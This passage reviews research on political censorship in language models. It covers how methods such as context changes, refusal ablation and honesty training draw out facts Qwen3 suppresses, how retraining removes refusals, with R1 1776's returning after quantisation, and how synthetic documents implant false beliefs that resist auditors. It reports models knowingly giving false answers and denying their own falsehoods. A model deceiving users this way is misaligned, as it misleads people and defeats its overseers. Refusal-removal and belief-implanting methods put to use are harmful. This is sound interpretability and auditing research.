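Several of these tests included models from outside China. In Ozerov's chart, which appears to rank models from most to least favourable to China, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is above four Chinese models, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is below three American ones. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

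Models from outside China also refuse political prompts. *Model Audit* compares models' answers to such prompts in different languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) surveyed GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and France's Mistral on attitudes to countries and leaders, and found different national biases in each.

The most striking result for a model from outside China comes from *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), which tested models offered by European companies on Xinjiang, Tiananmen and other sensitive subjects. In Chinese, Mistral Medium denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, although the samples in those languages were much smaller. American models denied that the camps existed in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese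 to write a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June 1989, sometimes citing Chinese law.

Chinese rules are unlikely to have led a French company to train its model this way. Mistral Medium more likely learned the denial from Chinese-language training text, consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' argument, or from the outputs of a Chinese model. Qwen and DeepSeek also learn from Chinese text, so some of their slant in Chinese may come from that text, and removing refusals from their fine-tuning data would not remove that part of the slant.

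## What Qwen3 still knows about censored subjects

A Chinese model that picked up its slant from its original training text may just be repeating what it learned. But if later training added the slant, the model may also know the facts it omits or denies. Casademunt and colleagues looked for such facts in two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also accepts images. Both are ordinary releases, unlike the Taboo models.

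### The test questions

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, among them Xinjiang, the Dalai Lama, the dissident Liu Xiaobo and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 for a falsehood to 100 for a correct answer, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

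A question that Qwen3 always refused would average 50, and one that drew false answers would average less, so this procedure selects falsehoods over refusals. Casademunt and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to study honesty rather than ways around refusals. But the test therefore covers roughly the worst tenth of a list already meant to be sensitive, and the rates below can't show how often Qwen3 misleads people about China in general. The test also covers topics unevenly, with ten questions on Tibet and only two on COVID-19.

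The answer key has more than 1,500 facts, drawn from GPT-4.1-mini's replies. For a question about what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the key includes his part in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and the fact that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each of Qwen3's replies with the key and marked each fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted. It also gave each reply an overall honesty score, but the counts of facts in each category are more informative, because the score is low for refusals too and a refusal isn't necessarily dishonest.

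In a single reply, Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts on average, and 37% of its replies contained a falsehood. Qwen3-8B mentioned 14%, and 45% of its replies contained a falsehood. Over ten replies to each question, the 32B model mentioned 69% of the facts and the 8B model 26%.

### Knowledge or luck

Casademunt and colleagues infer that if a model sometimes answers correctly, it has the knowledge and its false answers reflect suppression. But the correct answers might be guesses. Some facts in the answer key are easy to guess, such as "torture" for a question about how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. Ten replies also make a lucky guess more likely, since a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right will be right at least once in ten tries 89% of the time.

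But guessing can't explain details like the link between Charter 08 and Charter 77, or why Qwen3 gave many more correct facts under methods that supplied no information about the censored subjects.

It is harder to tell whether a particular false answer comes from suppression or from bad memory. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, an essay on using Chinese models to study hidden knowledge, describes an investigation of what Kimi K2 knew about an attack in Zhuhai in November 2024, when a driver killed 35 people. Kimi first said that no credible report of an attack existed, then gave the wrong month and added a knife attack that never happened. It also denied knowing what happened to the driver, and the investigators concluded that it didn't know. An automated investigator later got Kimi to report the driver's execution and its exact date.

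The essay attributes Kimi's errors to a mixture of faulty recall and censorship. Faulty recall probably also contributes to some of Qwen3's false answers, so a false answer isn't always a case of suppression, even when the model has knowledge of the subject.

### What brought out more of the facts

The methods fall into four families: changing the context in which the question appears, removing the model's refusal behaviour, steering its activations towards truthfulness, and training it to be honest about unrelated matters. The table gives results for single replies.

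| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-32B: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: replies with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| None, with extra reasoning | 48.3% | 36.6% | 13.3% | 44.8% |
| Context: instruction to be honest | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Context: unrelated exchanges first | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
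| Context: plain text instead of a chat | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Refusal behaviour removed | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Activations steered | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Honesty training | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the models had only needed more time to recall the facts. The restriction probably affects the reasoning as well as the answer.

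Changing the context worked best on Qwen3-32B. Earlier exchanges helped even when they were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, so much of the effect seems to come from having a conversation in progress. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may affect the model less in a long conversation than on a single question.

Instructing the 8B model to be honest cut its false replies from 45% to 36% but raised its refusals from 18% to 35%. The number of facts it mentioned barely rose.

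Removing the refusal behaviour cut refusals to less than 1% in both models, but it had the opposite side effect of raising the 8B model's false replies from 45% to 58%. The 8B model evidently gave false answers to many questions it would otherwise have refused, so refusing and stating falsehoods must be at least partly separate in it.

False answers are also harder for an auditor to deal with than refusals. An auditor can repeat a refused question until the model answers it, but when the model gives several conflicting answers, the auditor has to know which one is right. One investigator in *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* knew nothing about Falun Gong, tried to learn about it from a Qwen3 model alone, and came away believing that it was a small organisation whose members had been convicted of ordinary crimes. In fact, Falun Gong had tens of millions of practitioners at its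 peak, and international investigations have documented torture and deaths in custody.

### Honesty training on unrelated subjects

Honesty training had little effect on the larger model but a very large effect on the smaller one. In the training examples, a user asks an assistant that may have misled them whether its previous answer was honest, and the assistant replies truthfully. The researchers also tried a similar dataset, in which one assistant plays a mechanic who tells a customer that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, unlike those used in attempts to train away the censorship itself.

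After this training, the 8B model mentioned 52% of the facts in a single reply, up from 14%. Over ten replies, it mentioned 73%, up from 26%, and the share of facts it contradicted fell from 44% to 20%. Qwen3-32B gained about 10 percentage points in single replies and 9 over ten replies. Its 4-point fall in false replies is within the margin of error.

One of at least three possible explanations is that any further training weakens the restriction. In support of this, training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of chat examples, made answers more truthful. But when the researchers had DeepSeek rewrite Alpaca's answers and trained on those, answers became no more truthful. Further training alone therefore isn't enough, although this comparison used only the ten tuning questions.

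The difference between the two versions of Alpaca suggests a second explanation. The original answers came from a Western model, and training on them may have moved Qwen3 towards Western habits of answering. That could explain the Alpaca result but not the main one, because Qwen3-32B generated the honesty examples that the researchers finally used. In general, examples written by Qwen worked better than those written by Anthropic's Claude.

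The remaining explanation is that the political restriction depends partly on the model's general tendency to mislead or be candid, which honesty training changes. If Alibaba's training had created a separate rule about Tibet and Tiananmen, training the model to admit bad advice about brakes should not have affected it. The steering result also supports this explanation. The steering vector came from general statements made under instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, yet it raised the share of facts Qwen3-32B gave from 45% to 62%.

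After honesty training, however, over a third of the 8B model's replies still contained a falsehood, so general dishonesty doesn't fully explain the restriction. Part of the restriction is probably specific to these subjects, and part is shared with the rest of the model's behaviour. A developer who trains a restricted model further for an unrelated purpose could accidentally weaken the shared part.

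### Judging their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge the accuracy of their own earlier replies. In one version, they presented the reply as another model's work, and in the other, they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate.

The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of untruthful replies the judge flags and the share of truthful replies it does not flag. Random guessing would score 50%.

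| Judge | Qwen3-32B's replies | Qwen3-VL-8B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, reply presented as another's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B was nearly as good as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini at judging whether replies were truthful. It correctly flagged 81% of its own untruthful replies and wrongly flagged 8% of its truthful ones. The 8B model correctly flagged 95.5% but wrongly flagged 29%. The 29% is rough because, judging by the percentages, only about 31 of the 8B model's replies counted as truthful.

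The 8B model did worse than chance when asked to confess, admitting to inaccuracy after 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones. Yet it could identify most of the same untruthful replies when they seemed to come from another model. So it had the knowledge needed to reject a false answer, but whether it used that knowledge depended on which model the answer seemed to come from.

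These tests left out borderline replies, which would be harder to classify. The label "untruthful" also covered replies that omitted most of the facts, even if they contradicted none. A judge might also recognise the tone of official statements without checking the facts.

The probe had been trained on pairs of identical statements, such as one about blue whales, with one made under an instruction to be accurate and the other under an instruction to be inaccurate. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 90 political questions in a much larger study. Its probes were trained on about 153,000 conversations, in which a false reply usually contradicts something established earlier. In five of the six models tested, the probes scored at least 98% at separating false political answers from true ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. They did worse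 on the smallest model. This test was easier than most real uses because it included only replies that a judge model had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful.

Frank shows how such results can mislead. A classifier trained on 48 prompts perfectly separated the political ones from the ordinary ones, but it did equally well when the labels were random. With thousands of activation values and so few prompts, a perfect fit is almost guaranteed. Both studies above avoid this problem by testing their probes on new material.

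Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. Under one of their criteria, a model believes something if it reliably says so once a pressure to say otherwise is gone. Most of the facts that the 8B model supplied only after honesty training would plausibly meet this criterion. There is no such evidence of belief for the 27% of facts that it still failed to supply over ten replies.

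### Conflicting training data

Another possible explanation for the mixed answers is that Qwen3 was pretrained on both official and foreign accounts, and the wording of a question affects which one it gives. The model would then contain the correct facts, but no later training would have suppressed them. Getting the model to state the foreign account can't rule this out, because it could do so under either explanation.

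Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, found a slant before chat training, in the pretrained-only model Qwen3-8B-Base. The study tested whether the model gives a true statement a higher probability than false alternatives in the style of official accounts. The model did so for eight of nine "neutral" facts but only one of five "provocative" ones.

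Sanchez concludes that the model suppresses what it knows as the framing becomes harsher. But the groups contain different facts, so the test can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of the facts. For example, the neutral item on Tiananmen concerns the use of the army against protesters, and the provocative one concerns censorship of the subject today. Random guessing among one true statement and three false ones would also be right 25% of the time, close to the result for the provocative group. The study does make it plausible that pretraining text contributes some of the slant.

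*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides evidence that later training also matters. It compared the base and chat versions of the older Qwen2.5 by training the base version to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text, then looking for prompts on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive prompts about China showed the largest difference of any group. With a pair of Llama 2 models, the difference on those prompts was below the average for harmless ones. So something in Qwen2.5's later training affected these subjects in particular, though a difference in activations can't show that the training suppressed facts.

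Casademunt and colleagues found that other Chinese models (GLM, MiMo and Kimi) answered the same questions much more honestly, although their developers presumably also use a lot of Chinese text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, because the questions are the ones on which Qwen3-32B did worst, but DeepSeek and MiniMax models also did badly on them.

The models' ability to judge their own replies is the strongest evidence that conflicting training data is not the whole explanation. Qwen3 usually marked the official account as false when the reply seemed to come from another model. A model that had learned two accounts and preferred neither would have no basis for doing so. Pretraining may well supply the official account, but Qwen3's tendency to give that account as its own answer looks more like a product of later training.

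### Larger models and the falsehoods that remain

The researchers tried the two strongest context methods on three much larger models. They left out the methods that need access to the weights, because of the models' size.

| Model | Facts mentioned: no method | Plain text | Unrelated exchanges | Replies with a falsehood: no method | Plain text | Unrelated exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
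| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8% | 61.8% | 74.4% | 37.6% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 52.6% | 45.2% | 43.8% | 13.8% | 31.0% |

R1 gained the most, and its written reasoning partly explains why. Before deciding how to answer the sensitive question, it often noted that the user had been asking a range of factual questions. R1 and MiniMax also often went on to write more sensitive questions, each with an official answer and a factual one. They had evidently learned which subjects China censors, though possibly from foreign articles about censorship.

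Increasing a model's size may reduce the problem without removing it. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods, but when the researchers applied no method, 44% of the replies from the 397-billion-parameter version in the table still contained one.

No method removed all the falsehoods from any model. R1's 5.6% is about as low as this test can measure, since GPT-4.1-mini contradicted the answer key in 3.9% of its replies. But the lowest rate for Qwen3-32B was 17%. Some of the remaining falsehoods may come from leftover suppression, and others may be ordinary errors about obscure events.

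The intervention can also damage recall. Frank removed the part of the activations associated with political sensitivity from four models, including Qwen3-8B. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth substituted the wrong historical events, with a fabrication rate of 72%. Frank attributes this to the model storing facts and censorship in overlapping parts of its activations. An auditor who saw only the fabricated answers might wrongly conclude that the model had never known the facts.

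### An American model as the answer key

All these scores depend on other models' judgement of history. GPT-4.1 chose the questions, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts, and Gemini checked both the facts and the replies. To check the facts, Gemini reported how confident it was in each one, with no documents to consult. An error common to American models could therefore go undetected.

The way the researchers chose the questions makes this worse. If GPT-4.1's account of an event is one-sided, a conflicting answer from Qwen3 would look false, and the question would be more likely to end up in the test. The judge's mistakes are therefore probably more common among the 90 chosen questions than among the original 960.

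GPT-4.1-mini gave 98% of the facts over ten replies, but that score isn't an independent ceiling either, because the answer key came from its own replies.

The answer key is more reliable on events than on explanations of public opinion, as an example from Hong Kong shows. On 31 August 2019, police used force against people inside Prince Edward metro station. The key includes that fact, which reporters and witnesses could document. It also includes the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation further entrenched public suspicion. That explanation may be right, but a reply that blamed rumours instead could be marked false.

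Claims of this kind mainly affect the size of the improvements. Every method was scored against the same key, but a method that only made Qwen3 sound more like an American model would also bring it closer to GPT-4.1-mini's interpretations. Scoring documented events separately from motives and causes would show how much of each improvement is factual. People could check the documented events in the key against outside sources, as Sanchez did for 31 facts using news reports and academic histories.

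## R1 1776 and other attempts to train a restriction away

If a restricted model still encodes the facts, further training might get it to state them. The search company Perplexity tried this with R1 a month after DeepSeek released it, and published the resulting open-weight model, R1 1776. Other companies have since modified Qwen models for the same purpose.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had human experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. It used the list to build a multilingual censorship classifier, then used the classifier to collect 40,000 user prompts that had drawn censored replies. Each prompt then needed a new answer with reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that Perplexity found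 it hard to get accurate, well-reasoned answers and did not disclose where they came from.

That averages about 130 prompts per topic, whereas ten examples were nearly enough to restrict a small model on Taiwan. Perplexity may have needed fewer than it used, though.

In an example that eWeek describes, Perplexity asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

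Perplexity's description page for *R1 1776* says that for the main test, the company wrote over 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and judge models rated how likely a model was to evade the question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company also checked that the model could still do mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity calls the new model's answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but a test for evasion can't establish accuracy, because a model that confidently made up a history of the Tiananmen protests would pass.

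### Answering and answering accurately

Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 had censored, on R1 1776 through Perplexity's web service. None of the replies were censored. They also made the original R1 reason before answering, without retraining it, and it then answered 97.86% of the prompts. The other 215 replies were still refusals or set answers, nearly all of them after full reasoning.

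By this measure R1 1776 did slightly better. But the researchers also had two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, choose the more factually accurate of the two answers to 600 of the prompts. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58.2% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. With 600 pairs, chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 called Qin a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, both claims are false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and Qin signed Charter 08 but didn't write it. The original R1 got this right.

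Naseh and colleagues suggest that the retraining may have made the model less factual. One possible cause is the answers used for retraining, which are undisclosed. They may have contained errors. If they also contained details that R1 had never learned, the training would have rewarded it for giving specifics whether or not it had learned them.

The comparison has weaknesses. The judges had to pick one answer from each pair, so the result doesn't show how many errors either model made, and R1 1776's answers may be only slightly worse. Both judges also relied on their own knowledge of Chinese history. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answers closer than R1 1776's to those of o3-mini-high in 69.8% of cases. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as relatively neutral, but the result shows only that R1 sounds more like another OpenAI model.

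Training can remove a model's refusals on a subject without restoring accuracy, especially if the developer checks only for refusals. Any answer on the subject ends the refusal, but an accurate answer also requires the model to have the right facts and to produce them instead of plausible inventions.

### Refusals that came back at lower precision

Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Rager and colleagues tested two copies of it that differed only in numerical precision, using their crawler, which gets a model to list subjects it might refuse and then tests each one. The full-precision copy refused none of the politically sensitive topics, while the lower-precision copy refused ten.

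Developers often store a finished model's weights less precisely to save memory, which is called quantisation. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 8 bits it takes up half as much, but each weight must then be one of at most 256 values. A simple scheme picks a step size s and replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Suppose s is 0.01 and retraining has moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.314. Both values round to 0.31, so the change disappears. A move from 0.314 to 0.316 becomes a move from 0.31 to 0.32, which is five times the actual change. Over billions of weights such errors mostly cancel out, and a quantised model usually behaves much like the original.

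Rounding errors might not cancel out where a model is close to undecided. In an invented example, the log-probability of refusing a question about Tiananmen exceeds that of answering by 5 before retraining. If retraining lowered this margin to −0.5, the model would usually answer, but a rounding error of +1 would bring the refusal back. At −5, the same error would hardly matter. Rager and colleagues didn't measure this margin, so this is only a possible explanation.

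The form of the refusals suggests that the old restriction was still in the weights. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and gave the same stock refusal as R1. Rounding the weights might make a model less accurate or less fluent, but it would be very unlikely to recreate this exact pattern by accident. Perplexity's retraining therefore seems to have overridden the restriction rather than erased it, at least in this version.

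The test covered only one model at one reduced precision. The crawler counts refused topics, so it can't show what share of political questions the 8-bit copy refused, and it could miss an answer that repeats the official position.

Perplexity's customers were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full-precision model during development but served a quantised one, which was more heavily censored. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues tested the same service and found no censorship, most likely because they tested it after the fix.

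The full-precision model passed the crawler's test as well, so Perplexity's choice of questions doesn't seem to have been the problem. Perplexity would probably have found the refusals if it had put the same questions to the model it served. Rager and colleagues, however, present the case as an argument for looking beyond a fixed list of questions.

### Modified Qwen models in 2026

On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English edition of anoni.net's report, describes the company's results. The original model gave censored answers to 98 of 113 Chinese questions (87%). On the same questions, the judge model counted 4 censored answers from the modified version (3.5%). With so few questions, the modified version's true rate could plausibly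 be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

On its page, Interpretic AI describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit", provides no paper or code, and doesn't name the judge or mention any human checking. This figure, too, comes from a company with a commercial interest and hasn't been independently replicated. The company tested the political questions only in Chinese, although the earlier Qwen3 models also censored answers in English. It warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one, which was also the problem with R1 1776.

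A week later, the American company Nous Research released its own retrained Qwen3.8-27B and did try to measure the difference. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) lists two to four facts for each of 803 prompts, taken from a dated source such as a news report or a statute. A judge model, not shown which model had written an answer, recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact. An answer that states every fact scores 5, and one that contradicts any fact scores 0. The judge separately marked answers that adopted the Chinese state's account as their own, and had to quote the phrase that showed this.

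| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers adopting the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B (the retrained version) | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Inkling (the teacher for Arete) | 3.96 | 0.3% |

The two scores often diverge. Answers from China's GLM 5.3 include more of the facts than Arete's do, but 15% of GLM's answers adopt the official account. Answers from Google's Gemma almost never adopt it but still omit many of the facts.

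Arete improved on both scores, but the higher fact score doesn't necessarily mean that it learned anything about China. Answers that replace facts with the official account score 0. If all of Qwen's official-sounding answers had scored 0, its remaining 78% would have averaged about 2.97 (2.32 ÷ 0.78), almost exactly Arete's 2.98. Arete could therefore have reached its score just by answering the questions where Qwen sounded official as well as Qwen answered the others. Some of Qwen's official-sounding answers did state facts, so this probably accounts for only part of the gain.

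This is also a developer's own test, though Nous Research has published the prompts and grading scripts, so others can repeat it. A larger concern is that the test detects only one kind of slant. Nous Research says it trained the model to reinforce Western values, and the prompts cover matters such as state control versus free markets, where people disagree about values as well as facts. An answer that presented the American position as settled would count as free of propaganda. Nous Research claims only to have addressed "a potential root cause", not every behaviour that comes with the original viewpoint.

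### Keeping the safety refusals

A developer who removes political refusals usually wants the model to keep refusing to help with fraud or violence. Rager and colleagues found that the models they crawled, including R1 1776, refused largely the same requests for help with illegal acts, so Perplexity's retraining doesn't seem to have removed refusals in general.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, reduced political refusals in three Qwen3 models without retraining, by adjusting the models' activations as they answered. Their judge counted an answer as a refusal if it recited the state's position. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse.

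| Model | Political prompts refused: before | After | Harmful requests refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, adjustment based on varied examples | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 80B, adjustment based on fewer, China-related examples | 92% | 47% | 99% | 90% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, non-reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

Safety refusals remained fully intact in only one of these cases. The researchers tried eight versions of the adjustment on the 80B model, which still refused between 81% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on the version. They judged the 99% version best after seeing the results, so its refusal rate might be a little lower on new requests.

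García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that large models represent political and safety refusals separately, while small ones merge them. That would explain the 4B results, but three models are too few to show that size is the cause. The 24% isn't clearly better than a somewhat higher figure. The researchers had considered 30% to 40% a reasonable target because some of the political prompts incite insurrection.

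The researchers also didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate. All three work at Multiverse Computing, which sells access to modified models. In its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), the company promises identical behaviour on prompts that the original model didn't censor. But in the experiment, the 80B model's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%. The promise could still hold if the released model was modified differently from the one in the experiment.

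### Gone, or hidden from the test

If a model gives no censored replies to 10,030 prompts, the true rate on similar prompts is very probably below 0.03% (about 3 ÷ 10,030). But this limit applies only to similar English questions sent to the same version of the model, not to questions in Chinese or to a quantised copy.

A tester can try a modified model under more conditions, as Ozerov did by varying the language, the supposed user, the form of the answer and the software around the model. The model should pass under all of these, and on tasks that aren't about politics.

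Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder shows why it matters to test a retrained model on other tasks too. The company retrained the model to remove its political slant, and the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers to Hirundo's own 500 questions fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. It then repeated its test of whether the model writes less secure code for some clients. The three gaps it had reported earlier were no longer statistically significant, but another comparison still showed a significant gap between an American defence contractor and a neutral client. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the three gaps could have shrunk without disappearing.

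Passing more tests can't show whether a restriction has been erased or merely outweighed. To find out, a tester has to disturb the model, for example by quantising it or training it further on unrelated material. A more sensitive test would be to count how few censored replies the model must be trained on before the restriction returns. Running the same test on a model that never had the restriction would give a baseline. Llama 3.3 70B could be the baseline for the smaller R1 1776, since both come from the Llama family. If R1 1776 relearned the restriction from three examples and Llama needed thirty, some effect of DeepSeek's training would almost certainly remain.

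Such tests also matter for commercial claims. When Multiverse Computing (2026) announced uncensored versions of two more Chinese models in July, it contrasted its changes to the weights with prompts and filters, which it said "could resurface unpredictably". But Perplexity had also changed the weights, and rounding them brought the refusals back.

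## Implanting false claims with synthetic documents

Perplexity retrained R1 to state facts it had been leaving out, but further training can also replace a fact with a falsehood. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues implanted the same claim in Llama 3.3 70B and ran a much longer series of tests.

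The cake claim is a harmless test of a method with more serious uses. Wang and colleagues taught Haiku false information about four dangerous subjects, including how to make the poison ricin. When they got past its refusals, it almost always gave the false information. An implanted claim can also serve as a trap, leading a model with harmful aims to act in a way that reveals them.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

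The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The extra detail makes the claim easier to accept and answers questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

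A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists key facts and, for each one, the kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates several ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a large difference, but in June 2025 they corrected this, saying that it helps only modestly. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts were inconsistent with it, and revision was fixing those inconsistencies. The mistake showed how much consistency matters. Slocum and colleagues later confirmed this by editing poor documents in different ways. Making the documents consistent with the description and more direct about the claim helped a lot, while making them more realistic hardly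 helped. Replacing invented experts with famous institutions made no difference.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing only how many different prompts had produced them. Training on paraphrases of the original description was enough to make the model give the false answer when asked directly, but training on varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim to related problems.

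Generating 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) costs about $80. Models typically start to give the false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For fairly plausible claims, a smaller set repeated many times works just as well, but absurd claims need more distinct documents. One absurd claim was that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment. Cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the total amount of training held constant, lowered the share of answers that agreed with this claim from 80% to 50%.

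Language models tend to repeat the same details, so it is hard to get varied documents from them. Researchers who generated a large set of synthetic documents in 2026 found that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times.

Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama on the documents as if they were more pretraining text, using LoRA at rank 64. A rank-1 adapter did much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered after ten. The training includes no examples of a user asking about cakes, so any change in the model's answers to users has to carry over from the documents.

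### Keeping cakes out of other conversations

A model trained only on these documents mentions their subject where it doesn't belong. One of the false claims was that an FDA committee had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this claim brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. This behavior reflects the bias that Minder and colleagues found in such models' activations.

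Slocum and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts, a step that also weakens the tilt in the activations. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and leave the tag itself out of the training objective. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

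The model therefore learns that text about cakes is likely after the tag, but it doesn't learn to produce the tag. Users' messages don't contain the tag, so the model is less likely to bring up cakes unprompted, but it still gives 450°F when someone asks for the temperature. Together, the two measures remove most of the stray mentions and barely weaken the claim. The trained models still mention the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

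The tag also makes the claim harder for an auditor to find. Models trained without the tag or the web text could sometimes name the false claim when told they had recently learned something false, but they named it about as often when told they had learned something true. They were therefore probably naming whatever was most prominent rather than detecting a falsehood. Training with both the tag and the web text almost eliminated this ability. Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs still worked well, because the synthetic documents use words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text.

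### Recalled but not used

Researchers who build test models this way often have the opposite problem. The model answers direct questions about the claim in line with the documents, but ignores the claim when working on a task where it matters. For example, a model trained on documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may well write the same code as before when asked to tidy up a web service. It is more likely to use the claim if the documents cover that specific job, saying that European rules require a certain kind of error handling in such services.

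Leaving out the tag and the web text also helps a model act on a claim, for the same reason that including them keeps the claim out of unrelated conversations. A developer who wants this may have to accept that the model also raises the claim where it is irrelevant. The most effective remedy was to put the task's own prompt before each training document, but this made some models write like web pages and made them worse assistants. Success with this method is also less informative, because the claim may be tied to that one prompt.

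Slocum and colleagues report that their models used most implanted claims at a high rate in practical tasks, such as programming a smart oven. However, their scoring could miss some cases where a model failed to use a claim, because it leaves out unclear replies. In these tasks, the judge had to mark a reply as unclear unless it plainly showed knowledge of either the true or the false version. If a model ignored the claim and wrote generic oven code, its reply would often not be counted.

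### Three tests of belief depth

A model that repeats "450°F" may have learned only a stock reply. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact from pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

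The first test uses questions that don't mention the claim. Besides the oven code, the researchers ask about safety rules for heat in commercial bakeries. They also ask for rough estimates that depend on the claim indirectly. Slocum and colleagues' example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run.

They compared SDF with two cheaper methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the best one. The other method, direct weight editing, looks for the layer that stores a fact and changes it there. AlphaEdit, the version they used, adds a correction Δ to one weight matrix W, chosen so that

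(W + Δ)k ≈ v and ΔK₀ ≈ 0

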